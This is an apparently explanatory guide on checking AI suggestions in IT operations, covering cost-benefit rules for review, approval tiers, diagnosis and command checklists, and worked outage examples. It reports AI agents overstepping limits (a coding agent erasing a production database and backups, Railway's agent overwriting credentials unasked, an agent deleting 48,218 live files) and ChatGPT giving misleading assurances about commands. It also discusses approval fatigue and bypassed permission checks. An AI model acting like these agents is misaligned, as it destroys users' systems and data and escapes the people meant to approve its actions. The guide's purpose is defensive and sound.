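Making people look for mistakes can also lead them to doubt good work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several cognitive forcing methods on AI-written plans and drafts. Participants judged whether each plan or draft contained errors. They were right more often when it did than when it didn't, so they doubted good work more often than they missed errors.

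It is also unclear whether experienced staff should always hold off on asking the AI. In the reverse-engineering study, people who asked the AI all their questions on their first look at a piece of code understood the program faster than the average AI user. Basque and colleagues did not assign people to ask early or late, so the quickest analysts may have needed fewer looks anyway. But people who worked out more of the names and labels in the code themselves tended to understand it better, while the names the AI filled in made no measurable difference.

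## Deciding which suggestions need a human check

Checking takes time, and a team that receives hundreds of suggestions a week can't look closely at all of them. Many organisations have trouble deciding which to check. In Dynatrace's survey of leaders, the most common technical barrier to putting AI agents into production was a limited ability to set clear rules for when an agent should act alone and when it needs approval (45%, compared with 41% for limited visibility into agents' decisions). Dynatrace does not state what the 45% is a share of. The list of barriers expands on a broader answer, technical challenges in managing agents, which 51% chose. If only those leaders answered the question about specific barriers, the 45% would be about 23% of the whole sample.

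### When a check is worth its cost

One way to set such rules is to compare the loss a check is likely to prevent with the cost of making it. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

- p is the chance that the suggestion is wrong.
- d is the chance that the check catches the mistake, if there is one.
- L is the loss if the mistake gets through.
- c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time and a check catches 80% of its mistakes, so 4% of checks find a mistake. The tool suggests restarting a minor internal service, and a mistaken restart would cost $200. Checking first would prevent an average loss of $8 but cost $10, so the engineer should restart the service without checking. The tool then suggests a firewall change that would cost $50,000 if it were wrong. A check would prevent an average loss of $2,000 and cost $50, so it is worth making.

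A quick check may be worthwhile even when a thorough one isn't. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of when workers should hand tasks to AI, treats the depth of checking as a choice. A shallow check catches obvious errors, while a deeper one takes more effort because it may involve redoing the work or consulting an expert. If a two-minute look at the service's status page cost $2 and caught 40% of mistaken restarts, it would be worth making because it would prevent an average loss of $4.

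### Estimating the four numbers

To estimate L, a team can use its incident records to add up the staff time, lost sales and compensation for each past mistake of the same kind, then average the totals. The average should include mistakes that did little harm, because the outages people remember are usually the worst ones. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. Only 14% of the resulting incidents affected customers.

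The cost of checking, c, is mostly staff time. At $60 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $10. But if it delays the fix by ten minutes during an outage that costs $500 a minute, it costs another $5,000. With the same 5% and 80%, the check would then be worth making only if a mistake would cost more than about $125,000.

Records give a rough value for d if they show both the mistakes that reviewers stopped and those that got through. The result will be too high, because the records leave out undiscovered mistakes. Even 80% may be optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Once in each session, the agent's request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. If reviewers caught mistakes in firewall changes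 at that rate, each check would prevent an average loss of $340, still well above its $50 cost.

The hardest number to estimate is p. Incident records rarely show which changes came from an AI tool or how many correct suggestions it made. The FCA found that 1.6% of all changes and 3.8% of those firms classed as major led to an incident. These rates are a useful starting point, but they predate generative AI and leave out wrong changes that did no noticeable harm.

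A better method is to have someone check a random sample of the tool's suggestions, though this takes a lot of work and gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 5 out of 100 are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. The rate also differs between kinds of suggestion, and it can change when the vendor updates the model or the team's own documents go out of date, so the tool's average accuracy can be a poor guide to a particular answer. For example, Amazon attributes one recent incident in its retail business to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

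A team can often decide without knowing p precisely by working out the break-even error rate, below which a check costs more than it saves. For the firewall change, that rate is one mistake in 800 suggestions. The team would need to see about 2,400 correct suggestions in a row to be confident that the tool was that good, so it should keep checking firewall changes. For the restart, the break-even rate is 6.25%, which is too close to 5% to show whether a check is worthwhile, but a wrong decision about checking would cost only a few dollars.

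### Where the rule can mislead

The rule uses an average loss, which can hide a rare disaster. A $50,000 average could mean that 99 out of 100 mistakes cost nothing and one costs $5 million. A company that could not survive that loss should check more often than the rule requires.

The rule also treats each check separately, although reviewers have limited attention. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the catch rate for firewall changes fell in the same way, each check would prevent an average loss of $125 instead of $425. Checking dozens of minor restarts could therefore lead reviewers to miss harmful firewall changes, with losses far greater than the cost of the reviewers' time.

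Checks also sometimes lead people to reject correct suggestions, as some of the cognitive forcing experiments showed. If these rejections cause delay or leave a fault in place, the team should add the average cost to c.

### Three tiers

A team can do this calculation in advance for each kind of task, using three questions about how large the loss might be, because nobody will do it for each suggestion at three in the morning.

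1. Can the team undo a mistake? Mohr, Thykattil and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Management Has Outgrown Its Playbook*, describe a coding agent at the company PocketOS that erased the production database in seconds. It also erased the backups, which would have been the obvious way to recover.
2. What is the blast radius, meaning how many systems or users would a mistake affect? In the incident involving the outdated wiki, Amazon says its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have had.
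3. How soon would a mistake show? A firewall rule that blocks customers will bring complaints within minutes. A rule that opens one port too many may go unnoticed for months, even though removing it takes a minute.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses similar questions about reversibility and impact to decide whether to block an agent's action, allow it or ask a person. It warns that overly coarse categories will block safe actions, while overly fine ones become a burden to maintain.

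Three tiers are probably enough for most teams:

- Act and log: the engineer or agent goes ahead and records the action. This suits tasks that are easy to undo, affect little and would soon reveal a mistake.
- Check before acting: the engineer compares the suggestion with other evidence first. This is the default for everything in between.
- Second person must approve: a colleague also examines the suggestion independently. This suits tasks that are hard or impossible to undo, and those where a mistake could do widespread harm before anyone notices.

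The same cost rule can be used to decide whether to add a second reviewer. If the first reviewer catches 80% of wrong firewall changes, 1% of all suggested changes are still wrong after that check. A colleague who catches half of those prevents an average loss of $250 per change, and the second review costs $50. If a mistake would cost only $5,000, the colleague would prevent an average loss of $25, so one check would be enough. This assumes that neither reviewer checks less carefully because of the other.

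The table places ten common tasks in these tiers. A team's own systems may justify different choices.

| Task | Can the team undo a mistake? | Blast radius | When a mistake would show | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a read-only log search | Nothing to undo | One search | Usually at once | Act and log |
| Restart a minor service | Yes, in minutes | One service | Within minutes | Act and log |
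| Send a ticket to another team | Yes | One request | Within hours | Act and log |
| Clear temporary files from a backed-up server | Yes, from the backup | One server | Within hours or days | Check before acting |
| Reset an employee's password | Yes, but an intruder may already have used the account | One account | Perhaps after days | Check before acting |
| Roll back a service's latest release | Usually | All users of the service | Within minutes | Check before acting |
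| Close a security alert as harmless | Only until an attacker does damage | Possibly the whole organisation | Perhaps after months | Check before acting |
| Open a port in the main firewall | Yes, but not a break-in that follows | The whole network | Perhaps after months | Second person must approve |
| Give an account administrator rights | Yes, but not what the account has done | Everything the account can reach | Perhaps after months | Second person must approve |
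| Delete a production database | Only from a separate backup | All users of the database | Within minutes | Second person must approve |

Suggestions to close a security alert are the hardest to classify. A wrong decision could do widespread harm and stay hidden, which would normally call for a second reviewer. But SOCs receive far too many alerts for two people to read each one, so a SOC might reserve the second reviewer for alerts about administrators' accounts and critical servers.

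Changing how a task is done can sometimes move it to a lower tier. Installing a patch on every server at once could stop the whole business, but installing it on one server first limits the damage and gives staff time to notice a problem before the patch reaches the rest.

Amazon has also applied stricter checks selectively. After a brief disruption to one AWS service in December 2025, it introduced mandatory peer review for production access, although it blames the disruption on misconfigured access controls, not AI. NDTV, citing a Business Insider article on internal documents, reports that a senior executive announced temporary "controlled friction" in Amazon's retail business for changes to about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both accounts could be accurate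 if the extra steps depended on the system being changed, not on whether an engineer had used AI.

### Limits that practitioners set

Microsoft developers who work on infrastructure would set stricter limits on AI than these tiers do. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 860 Microsoft developers wanted from AI in July 2025, 101 of whom gave substantive answers about infrastructure and operations. This group wanted AI to gather evidence about incidents, draft configurations and prioritise maintenance, but not to make unsupervised changes to production systems, including rollbacks, patches and changes to security policy. They also wanted to keep irreversible actions out of automated workflows, and one would not give AI permission "to do anything but read and alert".

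The tiers also require a person's judgement for rollbacks, security changes and deletions. The main difference is the minor restart, which an agent could do alone under the "act and log" tier. The developers' limits would rule this out on a production service, even though the cost rule suggests a check isn't worthwhile.

Choudhuri and colleagues offer two reasons for the developers' caution. First, developers found the tools unreliable. This objection may weaken as models improve, and may already have done so, since AI has improved a great deal since July 2025. Second, developers wanted to stay accountable for decisions, even on tasks they thought AI could plausibly handle. The cost rule has no term for accountability, so a team that values it might keep a task for people even if the tool hardly ever made mistakes. Choudhuri and colleagues do not report how many of the 101 developers set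 each limit, so we can't tell how common any particular limit was.

A newer study found that people separate kinds of access along much the same lines as the tiers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about the permissions they give AI agents. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Most (69.2%) were less willing to let agents delete files, and 23.4% would never allow it. More than half (56.1%) would never grant root access, which gives full control of a machine. Most respondents used coding agents, so operations staff might answer differently.

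In the same survey, 67.3% of respondents were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task. A poor fit is a sensible clue to how likely a suggestion is to be wrong. If someone asks an agent to fix a printer and it requests access to the payroll system, it has probably misinterpreted the task. A team could therefore move any suggestion that doesn't fit the task up a tier.

### The case against approving everything

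A team could require a person to approve every suggestion instead of sorting tasks into tiers. A risky task would then not miss a human check because someone put it in the wrong tier. The usual objections are that this is slow and that people start approving suggestions without really checking them.

Checking every AI suggestion is slow. A team that receives 1,000 suggestions a month and spends ten minutes on each needs about 167 hours. If only 50 of them could do serious harm, the team could check just those for half an hour each, which would take 25 hours. Nispel argues in *Balancing trust and control to unlock AI-powered networking* that requiring approval for every decision limits what AI can do for a network. Nispel works for Extreme Networks, which sells networking equipment, but evidence from before generative AI supports a similar conclusion. DORA, a research programme on software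 delivery, reported in 2019 that approval by outside boards or senior managers slowed delivery, and found no evidence that it reduced failed changes. It recommends review by a colleague together with automated tests, and warns that treating all changes equally keeps people from concentrating on the risky ones.

The evidence that approval becomes a formality is more mixed. The FCA found that change boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some rejected none in 2019. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, but most of those are probably safe. Anthropic's test with planted commands provides stronger evidence, because about 86% of testers approved something clearly dangerous. However, the testers were not working on their own systems and may have cared less about the consequences.

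People seem to look harder when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests, though some of that difference may reflect how often people want to adjust a plan. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 20.6% said they approved requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both identify this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Microsoft has argued for referring only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people.

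Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn the safeguards off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. A team that requires approval for everything may end up with less checking than one that requires it only for risky tasks.

An automated check could cover the tasks that people no longer approve themselves. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test, and it did not get worse as sessions went on. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that reviewer the default. The commands were obviously dangerous, and a firewall rule with a plausible but wrong port number would be harder to catch. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

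## Checking a suggested diagnosis during an incident

Before rolling back a release, an engineer mainly has to check the diagnosis behind the rollback. If the release did not cause the outage, even a flawless rollback will not help users. The check has to be quick, and an engineer who knows the system can probably complete the seven steps below in about ten minutes.

### How often an AI diagnosis is right: Meta's Diviner

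*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent of the same name that has been used in several thousand incidents at Meta. The agent queries live systems, keeps a list of competing explanations and gives engineers a report with links to its evidence, but it cannot carry out fixes.

After each incident, an AI judge compared Diviner's investigation with the cause the engineers had established. Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of scored investigations and gave a useful direction in 60%, meaning it narrowed the search towards the right subsystem or type of failure. If the 60% includes every exact diagnosis, as seems likely, 15% of investigations gave a useful direction without finding the exact cause, and 40% did neither.

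Diviner averaged 80% for groundedness, which measures how well the cited evidence supports the agent's claims and each change in its hypotheses. The evidence has to come from the right system and period, and from a query that worked. An investigation loses credit for unsupported details, for contradictions, and for treating a failed query as proof that nothing was wrong. The judge scores the whole investigation, so a correct answer reached by luck can still get a low score.

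The 80% is an average score, so it doesn't mean that 80% of diagnoses were right or that 80% of reports contained no unsupported claims. A report can cite real errors from the right minute and still name the wrong cause, because the same errors may fit several causes. In a test on past incidents, Meta compared a Claude model working alone with the same model inside Diviner. Diviner raised the score for exact diagnosis by 11 percentage points but made no clear difference to groundedness.

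The 80% average is also hard to reconcile with Meta's breakdown by type of cause, in which one of the eight types scored 80% for groundedness and the other seven scored between 61% and 74%. The average probably comes from a different set of incidents.

In the same breakdown, Diviner found the exact cause of 55% of infrastructure, hardware and network incidents, 40% of those due to code, and 25% of those due to experiments. An engineer reading Diviner's report would want to know how often it is right when it names a release as the cause, but these figures don't show that because they are grouped by the incidents' actual causes.

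### The seven steps

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* describes finding a fault as forming hypotheses and testing them, a method older than AI. An AI tool supplies a hypothesis quickly, but engineers still have to test it.

| Step | Mistake it prevents | Sign that someone skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down your own first guess | Adopting the AI's theory because it is the only one available | The incident notes contain no theory from before the AI's report |
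| 2. Read the AI's proposed cause | Acting on a claim too vague to test | The engineer can't say what failed, when, and how that produced the symptom |
| 3. Open the telemetry it cites | Relying on a failed query or a misread log | The notes repeat the AI's summary, and nobody has opened the graph or log |
| 4. Ask what else would be true if it were right | Accepting a cause because it fits the symptom everyone already knew about | All the evidence for the cause comes from the original alert |
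| 5. Look for one observation that would rule it out | Collecting only support | Nobody can name a result that would have changed the plan |
| 6. Compare a rival cause | Taking evidence that fits several causes as proof of one | The notes mention only one cause |
| 7. Set a time limit and choose a reversible first action | Investigating without end, or making a drastic fix on a weak theory | Nobody knows when the checking stops, or how to undo the first action |

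The first guess can be a single line, even "no idea, will look at the database first". Some experiments suggest that recording an answer first reduces over-reliance. Engineers often have time to do this, since Diviner took a median of seven minutes to produce its first useful hypothesis in about 100 recent incidents. But Meta now also starts Diviner from earlier, more sensitive alerts, so its report may be ready when the engineer arrives. The engineer then has to leave it closed for a minute while writing down a guess.

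A proposed cause is easier to check when it is restated as a specific claim that could turn out to be false. For example, "The new payment code makes payment requests fail on every server that runs it" is much easier to test than "It's the release." An AI tool can also name the right component but get the rest of the explanation wrong. In tests on planted faults, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, found that even agents that named the right service reconstructed only part of how the fault had spread.

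When opening telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces that systems record about themselves), the engineer should confirm that the query worked, that it covered the right system and period, and that there is a normal period to compare with. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes an agent that tests a connection using the wrong port number and mistakes the resulting failure for a symptom of the outage. An engineer can notice the wrong port number by opening the query, but not by reading only "connection failed" in the report.

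Lu and colleagues examined 154 wrong diagnoses in detail, all from one agent running on either of two models. In 44% of them, the agent had not compared its evidence with data from a healthy period. In 40%, it had treated silence or missing data as a sign of health, although a service that has stopped sending logs may have crashed.

The fourth step is to look for consequences of the proposed cause that nobody has checked yet. If a faulty network link is making the website slow, other services that use the link should be slow too. Agents often skip this step. In 64% of the wrong diagnoses, the agent had claimed, without testing the connection between two services, that a fault passed from one to the other.

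To rule out a cause, the engineer needs an observation that would be very surprising if that cause were right. Choosing the right observation matters more than collecting many. One equally slow page that never uses the suspected link would nearly rule the link out, while ten more slow pages that do use it would add almost no evidence that it is at fault.

Checking a suggested diagnosis requires a rival cause because, as *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) points out, several causes can explain the same symptoms. The rival may be the engineer's first guess or the tool's second choice. In *TSG Suggester*, Pan, Ravva and colleagues (2026) tested a Microsoft tool that recommends troubleshooting guides for incidents. The right guide was among the top five in 82% of cases but came first in only 55%. Those figures are for guides, not diagnoses, but they are a reason to ask for a shortlist. The service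 producing the most errors may be affected by the fault without being its source, and in 36% of the wrong diagnoses Lu and colleagues examined, the agent had relied too heavily on the most prominent signal.

If the two causes still look equally likely, the engineer should set a time limit, perhaps five more minutes, and then act. Searching longer does not necessarily lead to a better answer. In Lu and colleagues' tests, one agent averaged 63 rounds of queries when its answer was wrong and 51 when it was right, probably in part because hard cases take longer.

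The best first action helps whichever diagnosis is right and is easy to undo. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 severe incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. Only about 28% needed an urgent code fix. Engineers dealt with many of the others by rerouting traffic, moving work between machines or adding capacity. A rollback may be harder to undo than it looks. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when dozens of changes go out in quick succession, returning to an old version can also remove security patches. Engineers need a separate check to carry out the chosen action safely.

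No study appears to have tested these seven steps on engineers during real incidents. The nearest evidence comes from AI agents. Lu and colleagues gave agents a profile of the available data before they started, a list of common omissions to avoid, and a final check of the answer against the evidence. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across all 14 combinations of agent, model and test set. People under pressure might gain less or skip the steps.

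### An outage with an expired certificate

Suppose an AI tool attributes a shop's slow checkout page to the latest release, as in the earlier example, but the real cause is an expired certificate at the payment provider. A certificate is a file that proves a server's identity. Once it expires, other systems normally won't connect to that server.

The alert arrives at 12:03. The on-call SRE writes "database overloaded, like last month" and then opens the AI tool's report. According to the report, a release that finished at 11:42 changed the payment module, payment requests are now failing, and the team should roll back. The SRE restates the diagnosis as a claim that the new code makes payment requests fail on servers running it.

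The graph cited in the report covers 24 hours, so the release and the errors seem to coincide. When the SRE zooms in, the graph shows that the errors began at 12:00, eighteen minutes after the release finished. The delay is odd, but the release could still be the cause, because some faults take time to build up.

If the new code were at fault, servers still running the old version should be fine. This team leaves one server in ten on the old version for an hour after each release, so the SRE can check them. Payment requests have been failing on those servers at the same rate, also since 12:00, so the release is very unlikely to be the cause.

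The SRE also rules out their own guess, because the database is responding normally. But the SRE has learned that the real cause affects both versions of the code and began at 12:00. Both versions call the same payment provider. The tool had shortened the error messages to "payment request failed", but the full text in the log includes "certificate has expired". A test connection from outside the shop's network gives the same error, and the certificate expired at 12:00.

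At 12:13, the SRE phones the provider, because only they can renew the certificate, and meanwhile sends a tenth of payments through the shop's backup provider. Those payments succeed, so the SRE moves the rest. Turning off certificate checks would also have brought payments back, but it could have irreversibly exposed customers' card details to anyone impersonating the provider.

If the SRE had rolled back at 12:05, the page would have stayed slow. Ghosh and colleagues note that a rollback that fails to restore service weakens the theory that the change alone was to blame. But the old servers provided the same evidence without a change to the live system.

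### What a passed check is worth

Diviner's 45% can serve as a starting probability that a diagnosis is right. That figure may be a little low for a tool that names a definite cause, because Diviner sometimes returns only a partial assessment. Another company's tool could be much better or worse.

Suppose a check passes 90% of right diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 diagnoses, 450 are right and 550 are wrong, so the check passes 405 right ones and 110 wrong ones. A diagnosis that passes therefore has a 405 in 515 chance of being right, or about 79%.

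A second, independent check with the same error rates would pass about 365 of those 405 right diagnoses and 22 of the 110 wrong ones, so a diagnosis that passes both checks has about a 94% chance of being right. One that fails the first check has about a 9% chance.

A check is useful when a true cause passes it much more often than a false one, as with the invented rates of 90% and 20%. The failing payment requests are a poor check on the theory that the release caused the incident, because an expired certificate would explain them almost as well. If a true cause passes a check 95% of the time and a false one 90%, a pass raises the probability that the suggested cause is right only from 45% to 46%.

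The 94% also depends on the two checks being independent, meaning that a false cause that has passed the first check is no more likely than any other false cause to pass the second. Checks on the same data are rarely independent. Suppose the SRE had looked at the graph of payment errors and then read a summary of the payment error log. Both describe the same failed requests, so whatever made the release look like the cause in the graph would also make it look like the cause in the summary.

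If the second check passes 98% of the true causes that passed the first check and 80% of the false ones, a second pass raises the probability that the suggested cause is true from 79% to only 82%. If the second check just repeats the first, the probability stays at 79%, though the engineer will probably feel more confident. The servers on the old version were a better second check because they could have contradicted the graph. But the two checks would not be fully independent if the same faulty monitoring system collected both sets of errors.

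### Fixation on one theory

An engineer who anchors on the first cause named may keep pursuing an unproductive theory. The engineer Lorin Hochstein discusses this problem, called fixation or tunnel vision, in *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, a February 2026 post on the blog Surfing Complexity. Hochstein has seen AI coding tools fixate too and expects them to improve, but doubts that any single AI agent will ever avoid it completely, since intelligent people often fixate. A team has to recover from every incident, including those in which one agent gets stuck, so it will eventually need several responders, whether people or AI agents.

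There is some evidence that AI agents fixate on early theories when diagnosing faults. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) studied how six openly available models diagnosed simulated faults. A model was at least 45% less likely to reach the right answer when it settled on one theory too early or kept a claim after contrary evidence appeared. Those models are now old, and most were weak at the task. Lu and colleagues still found that agents using newer models kept an early theory despite conflicting evidence in 32% of the wrong diagnoses examined. Neither study shows that fixation caused the errors, since a confusing incident could cause both.

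Hochstein recommends bringing in different perspectives. Several people can follow separate lines of investigation, or somebody can ask, "How do we know the problem isn't Y rather than X?" In the checkout outage, a colleague might have asked how the team knew the fault was in the shop's code and not at the payment provider. The question works best when it names a specific alternative, because people tend to answer yes to "are we sure?"

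Hochstein also recalls research in which each reviewer of a document read it from an assigned point of view, such as a user's or a tester's. An incident team could similarly have one engineer follow a single failed payment from the customer's browser onwards, while another lists everything that changed that day, including things outside the company. At least one of them should start without reading the AI's report.

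A second AI tool can give another perspective, but switching models within the same tool may add little. Lu and colleagues scored how similar the mix of mistakes was between agents, with 1 meaning identical. The same agent running on two different models scored 0.95 on average, and different agents scored 0.77. These scores compare only the types of mistake, so they don't show how often two agents would be wrong about the same incident.

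More responders also need more coordination. Hochstein calls this coordination incident management and, in February, knew of no AI SRE tool that attempted it. Somebody has to keep track of which theories are still open and who is testing each one. An AI summary can brief a newcomer, but it soon goes out of date as the incident develops. If one engineer rolls back the release while another switches payment providers, the page may recover without anyone knowing which change fixed it.

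## Checking a suggested command, script or configuration change

A correct diagnosis can still lead to a harmful fix. An AI tool may correctly trace an outage to a full disk and then write a command that deletes the wrong files. The eight steps below are for checking the fix. They take time, so the full set is for changes that could do serious harm.

### The eight steps

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
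|---|---|---|
| 1. Say what each part does | Parts that nobody asked for or can explain | A clear command that rests on a false assumption |
| 2. Confirm the options in the documentation for the installed version | Invented options, and options whose meaning differs between versions | Real options that are wrong for the job |
| 3. Confirm the target system and the permissions | A command aimed at the wrong machine, or an account with more access than the task needs | Harm to the right machine within the right permissions |
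| 4. Preview the effect with a dry run or a diff | Unexpected deletions and additions | Knock-on effects on other systems |
| 5. Try it on a test system | Crashes, error messages and many side effects | Anything that differs in production |
| 6. Apply it to a small share of production | Faults that appear only with real users and data | Rare faults, and slow ones |
| 7. Compare measurements before and after | Damage that produces no error message | Damage to anything the team does not measure |
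| 8. Keep a tested way back | Mistakes that got past the other steps, if the team can still undo them | Leaked data, and work done since the last backup |

Rollback comes last in the table because it is the last resort, but the engineer has to set it up and test it before changing anything in production.

Suppose an AI tool suggests this command to free space on a Linux server:

`find /var/log/shop -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete`

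Suppose an AI tool suggests `find /srv/app -type f -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete`. This command searches a folder and everything below it for files whose names end in ".log" and deletes those unchanged for more than 30 days. If `-delete` came straight after the folder name, the command would empty the whole folder, because `find` applies its instructions from left to right. An engineer who explains the command part by part has a chance to notice a misplaced `-delete`, but can't spot it from the tool's summary, "deletes old logs", alone.

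The documentation has to match the installed version because commands with the same name can behave differently. On Linux, `find` with `-mtime +30` selects files that are at least 31 days old. The Mac version rounds the age up, so it selects any file more than 30 days old. The difference could matter for backups that a team must keep for a fixed period, though it matters little for old logs. The engineer should check the manual rather than ask the same AI tool to confirm its own answer.

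An engineer can confirm the target by running `hostname`, which prints the machine's name. Engineers often have several terminal windows open, and production and test systems can look identical. The engineer should also check the account's permissions to see what a wrong command could damage. An account that can write only to the shop's log folder limits the harm from a mistyped folder name.

To preview the command, the engineer can replace `-delete` with `-print`, which lists the files without deleting them. If the list includes an audit log that the company must keep for seven years, the engineer will catch the mistake only if they know the rule. For a configuration file, the engineer can use a diff, which compares the old and new versions line by line.

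Test systems can be less separate from production than they seem. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an AI agent to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went smoothly, but the last used a test copy containing 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the live files. When the agent cleared out the copy, it followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes. An engineer can check for such links beforehand by trying to change a harmless production file from the test system. The attempt should fail if the two systems are separate.

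A gradual rollout matters more as the number of changes grows. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, Chase, United Airlines and others within six days. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that most came from system upgrades that went wrong, not from attacks. Wrong AI suggestions were not the reported cause either. AI tools are finding security flaws much faster, so vendors are issuing more fixes. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that some of those fixes are causing failures. Trying a security fix on a few machines for an hour usually adds little risk, even when a team feels it has to install the fix everywhere at once.

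The team should choose what to measure before making the change, and compare the changed machines with unchanged ones over the same period. If errors rise from 0.5% to 0.9% in both groups, something else is probably responsible. Without this comparison, the team might undo a good change.

### A Mac command that finds nothing

A command can pass most of these steps, do no damage and still mislead. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why does AI tell you to use Terminal so much?*, published in March 2026, examines ChatGPT's advice on finding out whether a Mac has ever detected malware. One of the suggested commands was:

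`log show --predicate 'eventMessage CONTAINS "remediat"' --last 365d`

The command searches the Mac's log for messages from the past 365 days that contain "remediat", as in "remediation". According to ChatGPT, no output would mean the Mac had removed no malware in that time.

The syntax is valid and each part means what it appears to mean, but Macs do not keep a year of log entries. The article describes a check of two Macs on 10 March. On the one with the longer records, a similar search found two entries from 11 February, more complete records from 2 March, and full records only from 6 March. The other Mac's oldest file of the relevant kind also dated from 6 March. A search for the past year would therefore have full records for only about four days, or roughly 1% of the period.

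Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that their Mac removed malware in the past year. If the search covers 1% of that year and finds nothing, the chance falls only to 9.9%. If an IT department ran the command on 300 laptops, 30 of which had removed malware during the year, it would most likely get 300 empty results and might then close its investigation.

According to the article, ChatGPT's suggestion also depends on every real detection leaving a message about remediation, and the author knows of no evidence for this. An empty result could therefore be wrong even for the four days the log covers.

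Before trusting an empty result, the engineer should check the date of the log's oldest entry. It also helps to search for an event that certainly happened. If the Mac installed a software update two months ago and a search for it finds nothing, the log cannot show whether the Mac removed malware that day. Lu and colleagues examined an AI agent's wrong diagnoses and found that the agent often made a similar mistake, treating missing data as a sign of health.

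Another of ChatGPT's commands was supposed to confirm that the Mac's malware definitions were up to date, but it lists the names of past updates without dates or version numbers. ChatGPT told the user to expect "recent updates" in the output. On the author's older Mac, the command printed 6,528 lines. A Mac with outdated definitions would print the same names, so even a long list is no evidence that the definitions are current. Users can catch this kind of problem quickly by asking, before they run a command, what it would print if something were wrong.

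None of the five procedures ChatGPT recommended worked as described. The commands only read information, so an engineer could reasonably run them without checking them first. The risk is that the engineer then closes a security alert because of the result.

### A rule that is valid but wrong for the network

A firewall will accept any correctly formatted rule, even if it doesn't suit the network. Suppose a retailer with 4,000 stores wants to keep guest Wi-Fi users away from its internal systems. According to the network documentation, guests in every store use addresses beginning with 10.20. An AI tool suggests blocking access to internal systems from `10.20.0.0/16`, the range that covers all 65,536 of those addresses.

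The new rule would disconnect payment terminals in 40 stores from the systems that process payments. Those stores connected their terminals to the guest range years ago, and nobody updated the documentation. The problem doesn't show up in a syntax check, in the one-line diff, or in the test lab, which follows the standard store design.

If the team tried the rule in ten randomly chosen stores, the chance of including one of the 40 would be only about 10%. With 100 stores, it would be about 63%. The team could improve its odds by choosing the stores most likely to be unusual, such as the oldest and those acquired from another company. It could also set the firewalls to log the traffic the rule would match for a few days without blocking it. Payment traffic in that log would reveal the problem before any customer noticed, although a connection that runs once a month might not appear.

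Exceptions to the standard design are common in real networks. An architect interviewed for EMA's survey said the company had 40,000 sites that were supposed to be identical but were not. According to McGillicuddy, people there changed cabling and added unauthorised hardware, and site managers did not follow the standards. An AI tool that has only the standard to work from would give the same advice for all 40,000 sites.

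*Incident Report*, a support case that the customer murphycrews posted on the hosting company Railway's site, describes a similar mistake. The customer's service would not start without its storage credentials. The customer already had a storage area with working credentials, but Railway's AI agent diagnosed a missing storage area, created a new one and replaced the credentials with references to it, without asking for confirmation. This is one user's account. If it is accurate, a diff would have shown the agent overwriting existing credentials, which makes little sense if the problem is that none exist.

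### Using AI to verify a change

The architect EMA interviewed at a large retailer called letting AI decide on configuration changes "a big no-no", but would use it for checks before and after a change. Other network staff also seem less interested in using AI for this work than for most other tasks. When McGillicuddy asked which network administration and engineering tasks they most wanted AI to improve, 36.7% chose change and configuration management, which ranked eighth of the nine tasks named. Half chose tuning how the network allocates its resources.

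The architect's division of labour makes sense because an AI error is likely to do less harm when the AI checks a change than when it decides on one. If AI decides on the wrong change, the network may go down. If it raises a false alarm about a person's change, someone spends a few minutes investigating. If it misses a fault, the team is no worse off than without the AI check, provided that people still check the change themselves.

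That condition is easy to break. Staff may stop looking at the measurements once an AI tool starts reporting "no problems found", as the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial often did with emails the agent had cleared. The checking tool also needs evidence that the suggesting tool did not use. In the guest Wi-Fi example, a second tool reading the same outdated documentation would approve the rule. A tool that compared card payments per store before and after the change would probably find the 40 affected stores.

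An AI check should return figures that an engineer can inspect. "Payments stopped in 3 of 100 stores after the change" is more useful than "verification passed". A simple script may be able to produce these figures without AI, and AI could then help work out why those three stores differ.

### Incidents in which people acted on bad advice

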